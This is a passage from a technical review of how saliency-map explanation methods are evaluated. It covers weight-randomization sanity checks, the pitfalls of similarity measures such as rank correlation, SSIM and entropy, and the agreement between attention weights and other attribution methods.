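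| 50% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With 50% shared zeros, the formula agrees with the simulation. With 80%, the share in a typical digit, the correlation can't fall below 0.97, however much the maps differ on the digit itself. A correlation near 1 is therefore not evidence that Integrated Gradients ignores the weights.

Results from Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* support the formula. They study data with many zeros, such as insurance and weather forecasting data, using a version of Spearman's correlation that does not adjust for ties. When the zeros are shared and the other values are independent, this correlation equals $3k(1-k)$, and its highest possible value is $1-k^3$. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula above. They also argue that judging the strength of a correlation in such data requires knowing the range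 of values it could have taken.

### Removing the zeros and keeping the signs

Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation for 50 MNIST images using only the non-black pixels. It dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, then stayed at about 0.4 as they randomized the rest of the network.

The remaining 0.4 comes from the image. Randomizing the weights makes the gradient effectively random, but the method still multiplies it by the brightness of each pixel, so brighter pixels tend to get larger scores in both maps. To check this explanation, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by pairs of random vectors and correlated the absolute values of the results. The average correlation was 0.424, about where the real maps had levelled off. The correlation on the non-black pixels was therefore no higher than two unrelated gradients would produce.

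Keeping the signs had a larger effect, reducing the correlation to 0 even with all the black pixels included. A random gradient is negative about as often as it is positive, so about as many non-zero pixels rank below the zeros as above them. The zeros end up in the middle of the ranking, where sharing them no longer creates a correlation. Pixel brightness also stops mattering, because a bright pixel is as likely to get a large negative score as a large positive one.

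This correction can't be applied to methods that discard the sign, such as Grad-CAM. When a method's signs carry meaning, taking absolute values can make its results appear to agree even though the evidence has changed completely.

### What a viewer sees

Adebayo and colleagues also found signed correlations of about zero in their full paper. They still treat the result as a warning because the pictures people look at remained alike. In their own experiment, they multiplied one input by each of two random vectors and found that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when the input is mostly zeros. Both teams therefore attribute the similarity to the input.

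Researchers disagree about whether the method or the visualization is at fault. Sundararajan and Taly blame the visualization, because taking absolute values gives evidence for and against a digit the same colour. When they displayed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as they randomized the network. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the maps from randomized networks looked disjointed.

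The sum of the scores also approached zero as the network lost its trained weights. By completeness, this sum equals the network's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. An ordinary heatmap doesn't show the change in the sum because the software stretches each map to the full range of brightness. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled their maps, and argued that a picture usually can't show a property such as completeness, so the property won't affect what people perceive.

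In the label test, the digit stayed visible even when they used separate colours for positive and negative scores. They warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. Neither team tested this on viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need to learn more about how people interpret such maps. The signed correlation is the relevant result for someone who uses the scores in a calculation, while the absolute correlation over all the pixels, including the shared background, is closer to what someone sees when looking only at an unsigned heatmap.

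### Similarity that comes from the input

Photographs contain fewer purely black pixels than MNIST digits, so shared zeros matter less, but brightness can still make maps similar. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares the absolute values of maps from trained networks and fully randomized copies on 565 ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16, the rank correlation was 0.013 for the plain gradient, 0.207 for Integrated Gradients and 0.216 for DeepLIFT. The last two methods multiply by the difference between input and baseline, which could account for much of the gap. Signed correlations would help to determine whether it does.

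The same experiment also shows how much the result depends on the measure. LIME and a version of SHAP score superpixels, which are patches of similar colour that an algorithm finds in the photograph beforehand. Their maps therefore follow the outlines of these patches whatever the network does. On VGG-16, both methods scored about 0.86 on the histogram-of-gradients measure, but their rank correlations were only 0.257 and 0.075. On ResNet-50, the randomized network's output did not depend on the superpixels, so both methods produced constant maps. Correlation with a constant map is undefined, and the paper sets it to 0 by convention.

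Cosine similarity, another common measure, works like Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the average score first. Two unrelated maps whose scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that an image classifier's built-in explanation map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomization. But the rank correlation across image patches turned negative, and the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores.

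A useful control compares the maps of two networks with different random weights. The networks share the input and the architecture but have learned nothing, so the similarity of their maps shows how much the input and architecture contribute. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber et al., 2026) ran this control on a weather forecasting model with about 4.8 million input values, randomizing all the weights at once, five times, and computing Integrated Gradients maps. The randomized models' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's maps. The maps also had almost no correlation with the spatial pattern of the input. Together, these results show that the trained weights influence the maps, which a comparison with pure noise could not show.

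They chose Pearson correlation because most of their scores were close to zero, which they expected to inflate Spearman correlation. By the calculation above, this inflation is a serious risk when the larger scores mostly have the same sign or when the tester takes absolute values. However, a few very large scores can determine the Pearson correlation.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

So far, the problem has been similarity that has nothing to do with the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that differences can be just as misleading. They start from the formula for SSIM in the previous section, which is a product of two factors. One compares the averages of the two windows. The other, which includes the small constant $c_2$, compares their patterns:

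$$\frac{2\sigma_{pq} + c_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2}$$

Their theorem assumes that the averages and variances are fixed and that the covariance $\sigma_{pq}$ between the two windows isn't negative. Under these conditions, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2}$$

The limit holds because the factor for the averages can't exceed 1 in absolute value, and the numerator of the other factor is smallest when $\sigma_{pq} = 0$. If $c_2$ is 0.0009, a common value for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and each window has a variance of 0.05, the limit is below 0.01.

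In a randomization test, low similarity counts as a good result, so random numbers unrelated to the network would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so switching to either measure doesn't solve the problem.

Noise can also hide a method's failure. Suppose a method ignores the network and outputs an edge map of the image with variance $v$, plus fresh random noise with variance $3v$ each time it runs. Two such maps have only the edges in common, so their covariance is $v$, while each has a total variance of $4v$. Their Pearson correlation is

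$$\frac{v}{v + 3v} = 0.25$$

Without the noise, the correlation would be 1 and the method would fail. The noise lowers the correlation, which makes the method appear to respond to randomization. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, for example, treats correlations below 0.5 as a sign of large changes, and this method's correlation would be below 0.5.

Running the method twice on the unchanged network would reveal the problem, because those two maps would also correlate at only 0.25. This check doesn't work for the plain gradient, which gives the same map every time. In deep ReLU networks, though, the gradient varies from pixel to pixel much as random noise does, so new weights produce a new pattern and the similarity falls. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of randomization from the amount of noise in a method's maps. The gradient's noisy pattern does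 depend on the weights, so the gradient passes a test of whether the map changes. But it would be a mistake to rank it above a less noisy method because its map changes more.

Researchers still interpret low scores too favorably. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a score of 0.051 for a new attribution method and concludes that the attribution depends on how the model works, although a random map could have scored as low.

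Rescaling can distort SSIM in the other direction. Researchers often divide each map by its largest absolute value, which a single extreme pixel can determine. In the example with variances of 0.05, suppose each map also contains one pixel outside the window with a score of 100. Dividing by 100 shrinks the variances to 0.000005, and the limit rises from below 0.01 to 0.99. Two unrelated windows with equal averages would then look almost identical. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared score, which varies less from map to map and ensures that zero still means no contribution.

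### Guided backpropagation does well on an occlusion test

A conflict between two kinds of test prompted Binder and colleagues to study the problem. They ran randomization tests and a removal test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, averaging the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. For the removal test, they replaced the 30 patches with the highest average attribution in each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. They then measured how far the network's score fell.

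Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the randomization test. On the removal test, it did substantially better than all three, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. This strong disagreement between the tests suggests that the randomization score does not measure the general quality of an attribution.

The removal test doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is the more faithful method. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input, so it tends to highlight detailed patches, which are also the patches that blurring changes most. An edge detector might do well for the same reason, but the comparison did not include one. Binder and colleagues accept that removal tests are imperfect, because the tests create implausible images and their results depend on what replaces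 the removed patches. Five of the six had also helped to introduce layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that gained from the comparison.

They recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects a map, not to compare methods that pass. The next section covers their argument that part of a faithful map should survive randomization. Researchers don't always follow the recommendation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites these shortcomings and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but then describes the version of its own method with the lowest similarity as performing best.

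### Averaging over noisy inputs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes. One is a smoothed version of the test, which computes maps for many noisy copies of the input, averages them separately for the trained and randomized networks, and compares the two averages. In the example of the edge map with added noise, averaging 50 maps would cut the noise variance from $3v$ to $0.06v$ and raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.94, revealing that the method ignores the network.

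The team tested seven attribution methods on ImageNet, randomizing the networks from the first layer upwards. With 50 noisy copies, SSIM rose most for gradient-based methods such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. It hardly changed for guided backpropagation and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. One would expect this pattern if noise had been lowering the gradient methods' scores.

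| Network | Largest SSIM gap between methods, original test | Largest gap, smoothed test |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Most of the gap remained. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the largest differences between methods.

The smoothed test averages maps over 50 noisy copies of each input, which takes 50 times as many attributions. Using more copies, up to 300, changed the results little. A deeper problem is that SmoothGrad also averages maps over noisy inputs, so the test of the plain gradient becomes a test of a smoothed gradient, which isn't the method people would use. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing blurs this distinction, and that noise may be a real property of a method that a test shouldn't remove.

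### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The entropy-based version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into $B$ bins, as in a histogram, and calculates the entropy from the share $p_b$ of scores in each bin:

$$\xi = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Entropy is zero if all the scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly over all the bins. The test result is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

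$$\frac{\xi_{\text{randomized}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

For example, if a trained network's map has three quarters of its scores in one bin and a quarter in another, its entropy is 0.56. If the scores spread evenly over four bins after randomization, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the result, which is the relative increase, is 1.47. Hedström and colleagues expect a positive result from a faithful method because randomizing a network makes its output more disordered.

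This version keeps the signs, needs only two maps per input and doesn't depend on the order in which the tester randomizes the layers. It also handles random attributions better. A map of random numbers has about the same entropy before and after randomization, so its result is close to zero. In experiments with ten attribution methods, random attributions consistently ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP-ε ranked below them by small margins.

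The rankings of real methods also changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of the original test. No method came first on every dataset and network.

But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomization moved all the high scores from a bird to the sky without changing their values, the entropy would stay the same and the result would be zero, as if the map hadn't changed. The starting entropy also limits the result. For a map that begins at 90% of the maximum entropy, the result can't exceed 0.11, however much the map changes. The entropy-based version may therefore put some methods at a disadvantage just because their maps are already complex. Hedström and colleagues also note that results may depend on the size of the objects in the images and the number of bins.

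The reliability comparison used small changes to the inputs or weights, which should not affect the results, and disruptive changes, which should. A perfect test would score 1. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of attribution methods, the original test averaged 0.61, the smoothed version 0.62 and the entropy-based version 0.65. In every combination, one of the two modified versions scored highest, but many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

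Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, compared ten measures of explanation quality, including the randomization test, on satellite and aerial images. They found that measures based on randomization or on robustness to small changes gave more stable results than removal tests or tests of whether a map highlights the right area. A stable measure is easier to use, but it can still be consistently wrong.

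## What passing or failing the randomization test implies

A method fails the randomization test if its map for a trained network closely resembles its map for a randomized copy. *Playing the network backward*, for example, takes high similarity after full randomization as a sign that a method merely responds to edges and textures in the input. That inference needs three premises:

1. An explanation of a model must depend on the model.
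2. The randomized network uses this input differently from the trained one.
3. The similarity measure registers that difference.

As the previous section described, shared zeros, discarded signs and noise can all undermine the third premise. The critics accept the first, and Binder and colleagues say explicitly that they do not question whether good attributions should be sensitive to a model's weights. The second premise should not be taken for granted, because a network can still rely on the same parts of the picture after randomization changes its prediction.

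### When the object is the right answer for both networks

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld make this objection with MNIST. Each image contains one digit on an empty background, so a trained network has to use the digit. A random network's output may also depend mainly on the digit, because the image contains nothing else. If so, a faithful method should highlight the digit for both networks, and similar maps are not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that something similar happens on ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

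Even a random network's outputs contain useful information. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note that a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a random convolutional network reaches about 4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for guessing among its 1,000 classes. They therefore consider it "way too strong" to demand that a random network's map contain no information, and ask only that the map change notably as the weights become random.

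Yona and Greenfeld put their objection in the form of a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The variables are the task $T$, the image $X$, the choice of model $M$ (trained or random) and the map $S$:

$$M \rightarrow S, \qquad M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$$

The map depends on the model and the image. The task affects the model, because the trained network learned that task, and it affects the image, because the tester draws images from it. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the second path confounds the comparison, and that the tester should average the effect of swapping models over several tasks:

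$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[ S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big] \, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. The original test is the special case with a single natural task.

The graph does not quite support the word "confounds", because the second path runs through the image, and the original test already blocks that path by comparing both networks on the same image. The objection still holds without the graph. How much a faithful map should change depends on what the trained network learned to use, so a task that leads every network to the same object is poorly suited to testing whether maps change.

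### Three tasks that separate trained from random networks

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what a random network responds to.

| Task | Images | What the network predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-deleted digits | MNIST digits, about half of them missing their bottom half | Whether the digit is complete | Perfect |
| Added shapes | MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | The shape (one network) or the digit (another) | 99% each |
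| Paired photographs | Two small ImageNet pictures in one image, each from a different group of five classes | The class of the picture from the first group | About 77% |

Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks. On ordinary, complete digits, the network trained to spot missing halves produced maps clearly different from those of a random network. In the second task, the map highlighted either the shape or the digit, depending on which one the network had learned to predict. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label, the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a network trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs covered both pictures. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

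Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores, and covers only these two methods. Relying on visual judgment is a weakness, since the debate began with a warning about it. Still, a highlight that moves from a digit to a rectangle is hard to attribute to wishful thinking by the viewer.

The experiments also can't show which layers the maps depend on, because the networks they compare can differ in every layer. Nie and colleagues had already found that guided backpropagation responds to the early layers, whose trained filters remove much of the background. A harder test would train one set of convolutional layers, add separate final layers for shapes and digits, and compare the maps from the two resulting networks. A method that ignores the later layers would give nearly the same map for both networks.

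### What top-down randomization leaves in place

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers keep their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

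To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomized everything above it with five different seeds, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Grass, skin and the surface of a lake had low relevance with every seed, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed prominent. The low-relevance areas also scored low in a map of the activations at layer 12, which doesn't depend on the randomized layers.

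We can estimate how much similarity this can produce with the formula for shared zeros in the previous section. If the lower layers ignore half the pixels and the other scores are unrelated, two correct maps will have an absolute rank correlation of about 0.86. Unlike the shared zeros from black backgrounds, which made the measure misleading, these zeros accurately describe both networks. A method could reach a much lower correlation only by giving nonzero scores to pixels that neither network uses.

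Skip connections can preserve even more. In a residual network such as ResNet, each block adds its output to a copy of its input that bypasses the block's weights. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. When they randomized one late convolutional layer, the map barely changed. Most of it came through the skip connection and stayed almost the same, while the small part that came through the random weights changed a lot.

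They describe this with an approximation in which $\theta$ stands for the randomized weights:

$$\hat{f}(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

Any linear attribution method produces a map that is the sum of a map for $A$, which changes, and a map for $B$, which does not. This is a good defence of methods that fail tests that randomize one inner layer at a time. It is a much weaker defence of methods that fail the cascading test, which starts by randomizing the output layer and so scrambles the class scores.

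### Strong activations tend to stay important

The third argument from Binder and colleagues applies to any ReLU network. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. The weights are normally distributed around zero. When the large activations add a positive total to the neuron, the probability that the small ones add at least as much is at most

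$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}} \right)$$

This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, which describes the ratio of two normal variables centred on zero.

| Ratio $K$ | Equal numbers of large and small | 25 small for every large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Many small activations can therefore make up for their size when their contributions are summed. But a viewer compares how bright two regions look, which is closer to comparing the average contribution per activation. By that measure, the probability for $K = 5$ with 25 small activations for every large one is only about 0.01. Binder and colleagues also estimated the probabilities for summed contributions, using the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, and found them fairly low.

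The theorem concerns a single neuron, and its extension to whole networks is based on observed maps. It also concerns size more than sign. A random weight is equally likely to make a strong activation count for or against a class. A bright region may therefore stay prominent in an unsigned map, but its sign should often flip in a signed map. Binder and colleagues agree that the randomization test is most misleading when the tester discards the signs.

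They suggest that the tester could either count changes only at pixels the lower layers respond to or remove the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They concede that these fixes are hard to define formally or must be tailored to each architecture. Randomizing from the first layer upwards, as Hedström and colleagues later did, avoids some of the difficulty because it destroys the strong activations.

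### Photographs and sentences give different results

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran cascading randomization on an Inception image classifier and on a BERT model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients both in the usual way and without the final step, which multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline.

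On photographs, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On text, it made little difference, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero either way. So the usual version of Integrated Gradients looked insensitive to the weights when tested on photographs, but clearly responded to them when tested on sentences.

The likely reason is that a word's score is the sum of the scores for the hundreds of numbers in its embedding. With random gradients, these scores largely cancel, and little of the input's own pattern survives. The scores for a photograph's pixels don't cancel in this way, so the picture remains visible.

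The experiment is small, with ten randomizations per layer and a repeat on ten examples. It still shows that a test result depends on the kind of data and the way scores are combined, as well as on the method. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

They also found that randomization made Integrated Gradients a much worse predictor of the image network's behaviour, raising its average infidelity from 2.8 to as much as 12.7 million. Infidelity is a squared error in the units of the output, so larger outputs may explain part of this increase, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues also suspect that random weights make the network less smooth. This fits Binder and colleagues' broader complaint that a randomized network is so unlike anything people would use that it is unclear which practical property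 of the trained network the test measures.

### Failures that need no randomized network

Some of the evidence against the insensitive methods avoids these objections because it doesn't involve changing the network. In the earlier result from Sixt and colleagues, for example, a method gave almost identical maps on a trained VGG-16 for the cat and the dog in one photograph. This counts against the method if the trained network uses different evidence for the two animals, and it requires no assumption about how a random network uses the picture.

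In another experiment, they replaced the relevance arriving at a chosen layer with random vectors and sent these back through the unchanged network. On both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the results converged towards a single direction for every method with a modified backward pass that they analysed except DeepLIFT. For the methods that converged, the relevance arriving at the layer therefore had little influence on the explanation, although it should have determined it.

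The network responds to both animals, so pixels that the lower layers ignore can't explain the cat and dog result. Skip connections can't explain it either, since VGG-16 has none. Sixt and colleagues conclude that a method can't explain a prediction faithfully if it ignores the last layer, because that layer determines the prediction. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still calls the combination of readable maps and insensitivity to the weights a key challenge for these methods.

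This is compatible with the results on the constructed tasks. A guided backpropagation map can move to the espresso because the early layers learned to filter out the baboon, and still fail to show a fault in the final layers.

### A method can pass and explain nothing

Passing the test is good evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful methods usually fail, and it is easy to construct a useless method that passes. For example, a method could compute a checksum of the network's weights and use it to seed a random-number generator that gives each pixel a score. These scores have nothing to do with what the network does with the image. The same network always gets the same map, so running the method twice would not expose the problem. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated map. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the correlation between the two maps will usually be within 0.01 of zero, which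 is about as good a result as the test allows.

This method would fail one extra check. In a ReLU network, the tester can double the weights and bias going into a neuron and halve the weights coming out of it, which leaves the network's output the same for every input. The plain gradient also stays the same, but the seeded map changes completely.

Another useless method, which computes the plain gradient and turns the map upside down, passes even that check. Correlation compares each position in one map with the same position in the other, so flipping both maps doesn't change it. The flipped method therefore gets the same correlation as the gradient at every step of the test, although it highlights the ground when the network is using the sky. Reversing the sign of every importance score in both maps also leaves the correlation unchanged. To catch either error, the tester has to measure how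 the model responds to particular pixels, for instance with a removal test.

### A method designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, modified gradient times input so that its maps would respond to randomization. Their method computes a map for every class and compares each pixel's scores across the maps. A pixel that counts in favour of the chosen class keeps its score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a pixel that counts against the chosen class keeps its score only if no other class gives it a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to zero.

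The competition between classes almost guarantees that the method passes the randomization test. With random gradients and $k$ classes, the chosen class gives a pixel the highest score with probability $1/k$ and the lowest with probability $1/k$, so about $2/k$ of the pixels stay in the map, or 0.2% with 1,000 classes. (Gupta and Arora give $1/k$, which counts only the positive side of their rule.) When they tested VGG-19, the map went almost blank as soon as they randomized the output layer, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird in the photograph.

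They argue that competition does less damage in a trained network because the score of the predicted class is often two to four times the others, which ties its gradient more closely to the input. They judged the resulting maps by eye and found them comparable in quality to the originals. They did not measure whether the maps had become more faithful, and a small example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a network computes

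$$f_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad f_{\text{dog}} = 2.5x_2$$

and both features equal 1. The network predicts "cat" by 5 to 2.5. Ordinary gradient times input gives the features scores of 3 and 2 for "cat". After competition, the scores are 3 and 0, because $x_2$ does more for "dog". Yet deleting $x_2$ would lower the cat score from 5 to 3. The zero makes more sense as part of an answer to why the network preferred "cat" to "dog", since $x_2$ slightly reduces the lead. The method has changed the question, and the randomization test gives no indication of which question the user wanted to ask.

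A blank map can also be correct. *GeoXplain* (2026) tested attribution methods on Aurora, a weather forecasting model. After full randomization, three methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave nearly constant maps, and the plain gradient became negligible. A faithful map should look like this if the randomized model's output barely responded to the weather data. So a map may go blank because the network stopped using its input or because the method has a rule that erases noise, and the similarity score is low in both cases. *GeoXplain* treats passing the randomization test as necessary for trustworthy attribution but not enough to establish scientific validity.

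### Pass or fail, but by what standard?

Binder and colleagues recommend using the score only as a yes-or-no test, not as a ranking, but testers still have to decide how much change counts as an effect. Experts disagree on this threshold. The table compares two interpretations that both rely mainly on the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

| Method | Mucsányi and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey |
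|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Not convincing | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Mixed |

The test result can also depend on the choice of measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports results for SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, on VGG-16. When the last three layers were randomized, the Spearman correlation stayed at about 1.00, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. A tester who used only SSIM might pass a method whose ranking of the pixels had barely changed.

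Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026. One item is to report at least one randomization check, on either the weights or the labels. A separate item is to report a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability, so passing a randomization check doesn't replace either measure. They call the checks necessary for a method to count as an explanation but not sufficient, because a method can pass both checks and still be useless for a particular task.

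The claim that a method must pass the randomization test is harder to defend than the claim that passing is not sufficient. Sarpong and Commey note that the test's outcome depends on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset. If a method can fail on ordinary digits and pass on half-deleted ones, a single failure can't disqualify it everywhere. The map does need to change when the model's use of the input changes, so a failed test counts against a method only to the extent that the tester has reason to think the model's use of the input changed.

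When a method produces similar maps for a trained network and a randomized one, a tester can check whether the networks also behave similarly by deleting the same patches from an image in both and correlating the effects on their outputs. If the effects are similar, faithful maps should be similar too. But if the maps match even though the effects are unrelated, the maps fail to reflect a real change in the network. Removal tests have their own faults, but here they are only needed to check whether the two networks behave differently.

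Mucsányi and colleagues call a method that fails the test "unusable". That is fair if the method gives the same map for a cat and a dog when the user wants to know why the network chose one of them, but too harsh if its only failure is a high absolute correlation on centred digits.

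## Agreement between methods and stability across similar inputs

A randomization test correlates maps from two networks, while agreement and stability checks correlate maps from a single network. An agreement check compares the maps that two attribution methods produce for the same input. A stability check compares the maps that one method produces for two almost identical inputs. In both checks, a high correlation counts in favour of the method under test.

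### The dispute over attention

The best-known agreement check concerns attention weights. A common text classifier of the late 2010s used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the classifier used the weighted average to make its prediction. Researchers often displayed the weights as an explanation of the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights do explain predictions, they should correlate with other measures of feature importance.

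They used two such measures. One was the gradient. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. To compare rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Like Spearman correlation, tau runs from −1 to 1. The table gives the range of average values across tasks, which included answering questions and classifying film reviews, medical records and news articles.

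| Network | Measure compared with attention | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Gradient | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| BiLSTM | Leave-one-out | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| Simple averaging network | Gradient | 0.48 to 0.84 |

The averaging network did better for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. In this network, the hidden state $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights $\alpha$ fixed when they computed gradients, so for a score $f = \theta^\top \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, the gradient is

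$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \, \theta^\top \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so some correlation between the two follows automatically. In a BiLSTM, each word can affect every hidden state, so the gradient for one word also depends on the attention weights of all the others. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the problem. The network assigns a weight to a hidden state that carries information from the whole text, but people display that weight on a single word.

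They also tried changing the attention weights. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on the word "waste", but they found another set of weights that focused on "was" and gave practically the same prediction. They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace cautioned that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth, and that how strongly attention "should" correlate with them is subjective. They also acknowledged that the order of unimportant words adds noise to tau. But gradients and leave-one-out scores generally correlated better with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, even though noise would affect that comparison too. This is a good answer to the worry about noise, but it doesn't show that attention is the measure at fault, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure the effect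 of changing a word and would tend to agree for that reason.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, calling the correlation experiments "convincing" but criticizing the use of altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, breaks the model. They also argued that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

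Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks whose attention weights were all equal. On a dataset of posts about hockey and baseball, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.942 to 0.934, so attention hardly mattered to the result. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations came from the same dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that such datasets can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

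"Attention is not not Explanation" used the attention weights from trained BiLSTMs to guide a simpler classifier that looks at each word without its context. On long film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to predict the same labels while attending to different words. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contained useful information about the words, even though their correlation with the gradient was only 0.37. This doesn't prove that the weights describe how the BiLSTM used the words.

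### Established methods don't agree either

Several later papers treated a higher correlation with established methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured how well the established methods correlated with one another and with attention. They tested LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations to SHAP, Grad-SHAP (which builds on Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT). The models were a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the five datasets covered film reviews and pairs of sentences or questions. The team trained three copies of each model per dataset and explained 500 test inputs.

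Excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other, the average tau among the five established methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Attention's correlation with them was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT, so on DistilBERT it agreed with the established methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. The table shows selected results for short film reviews.

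| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |

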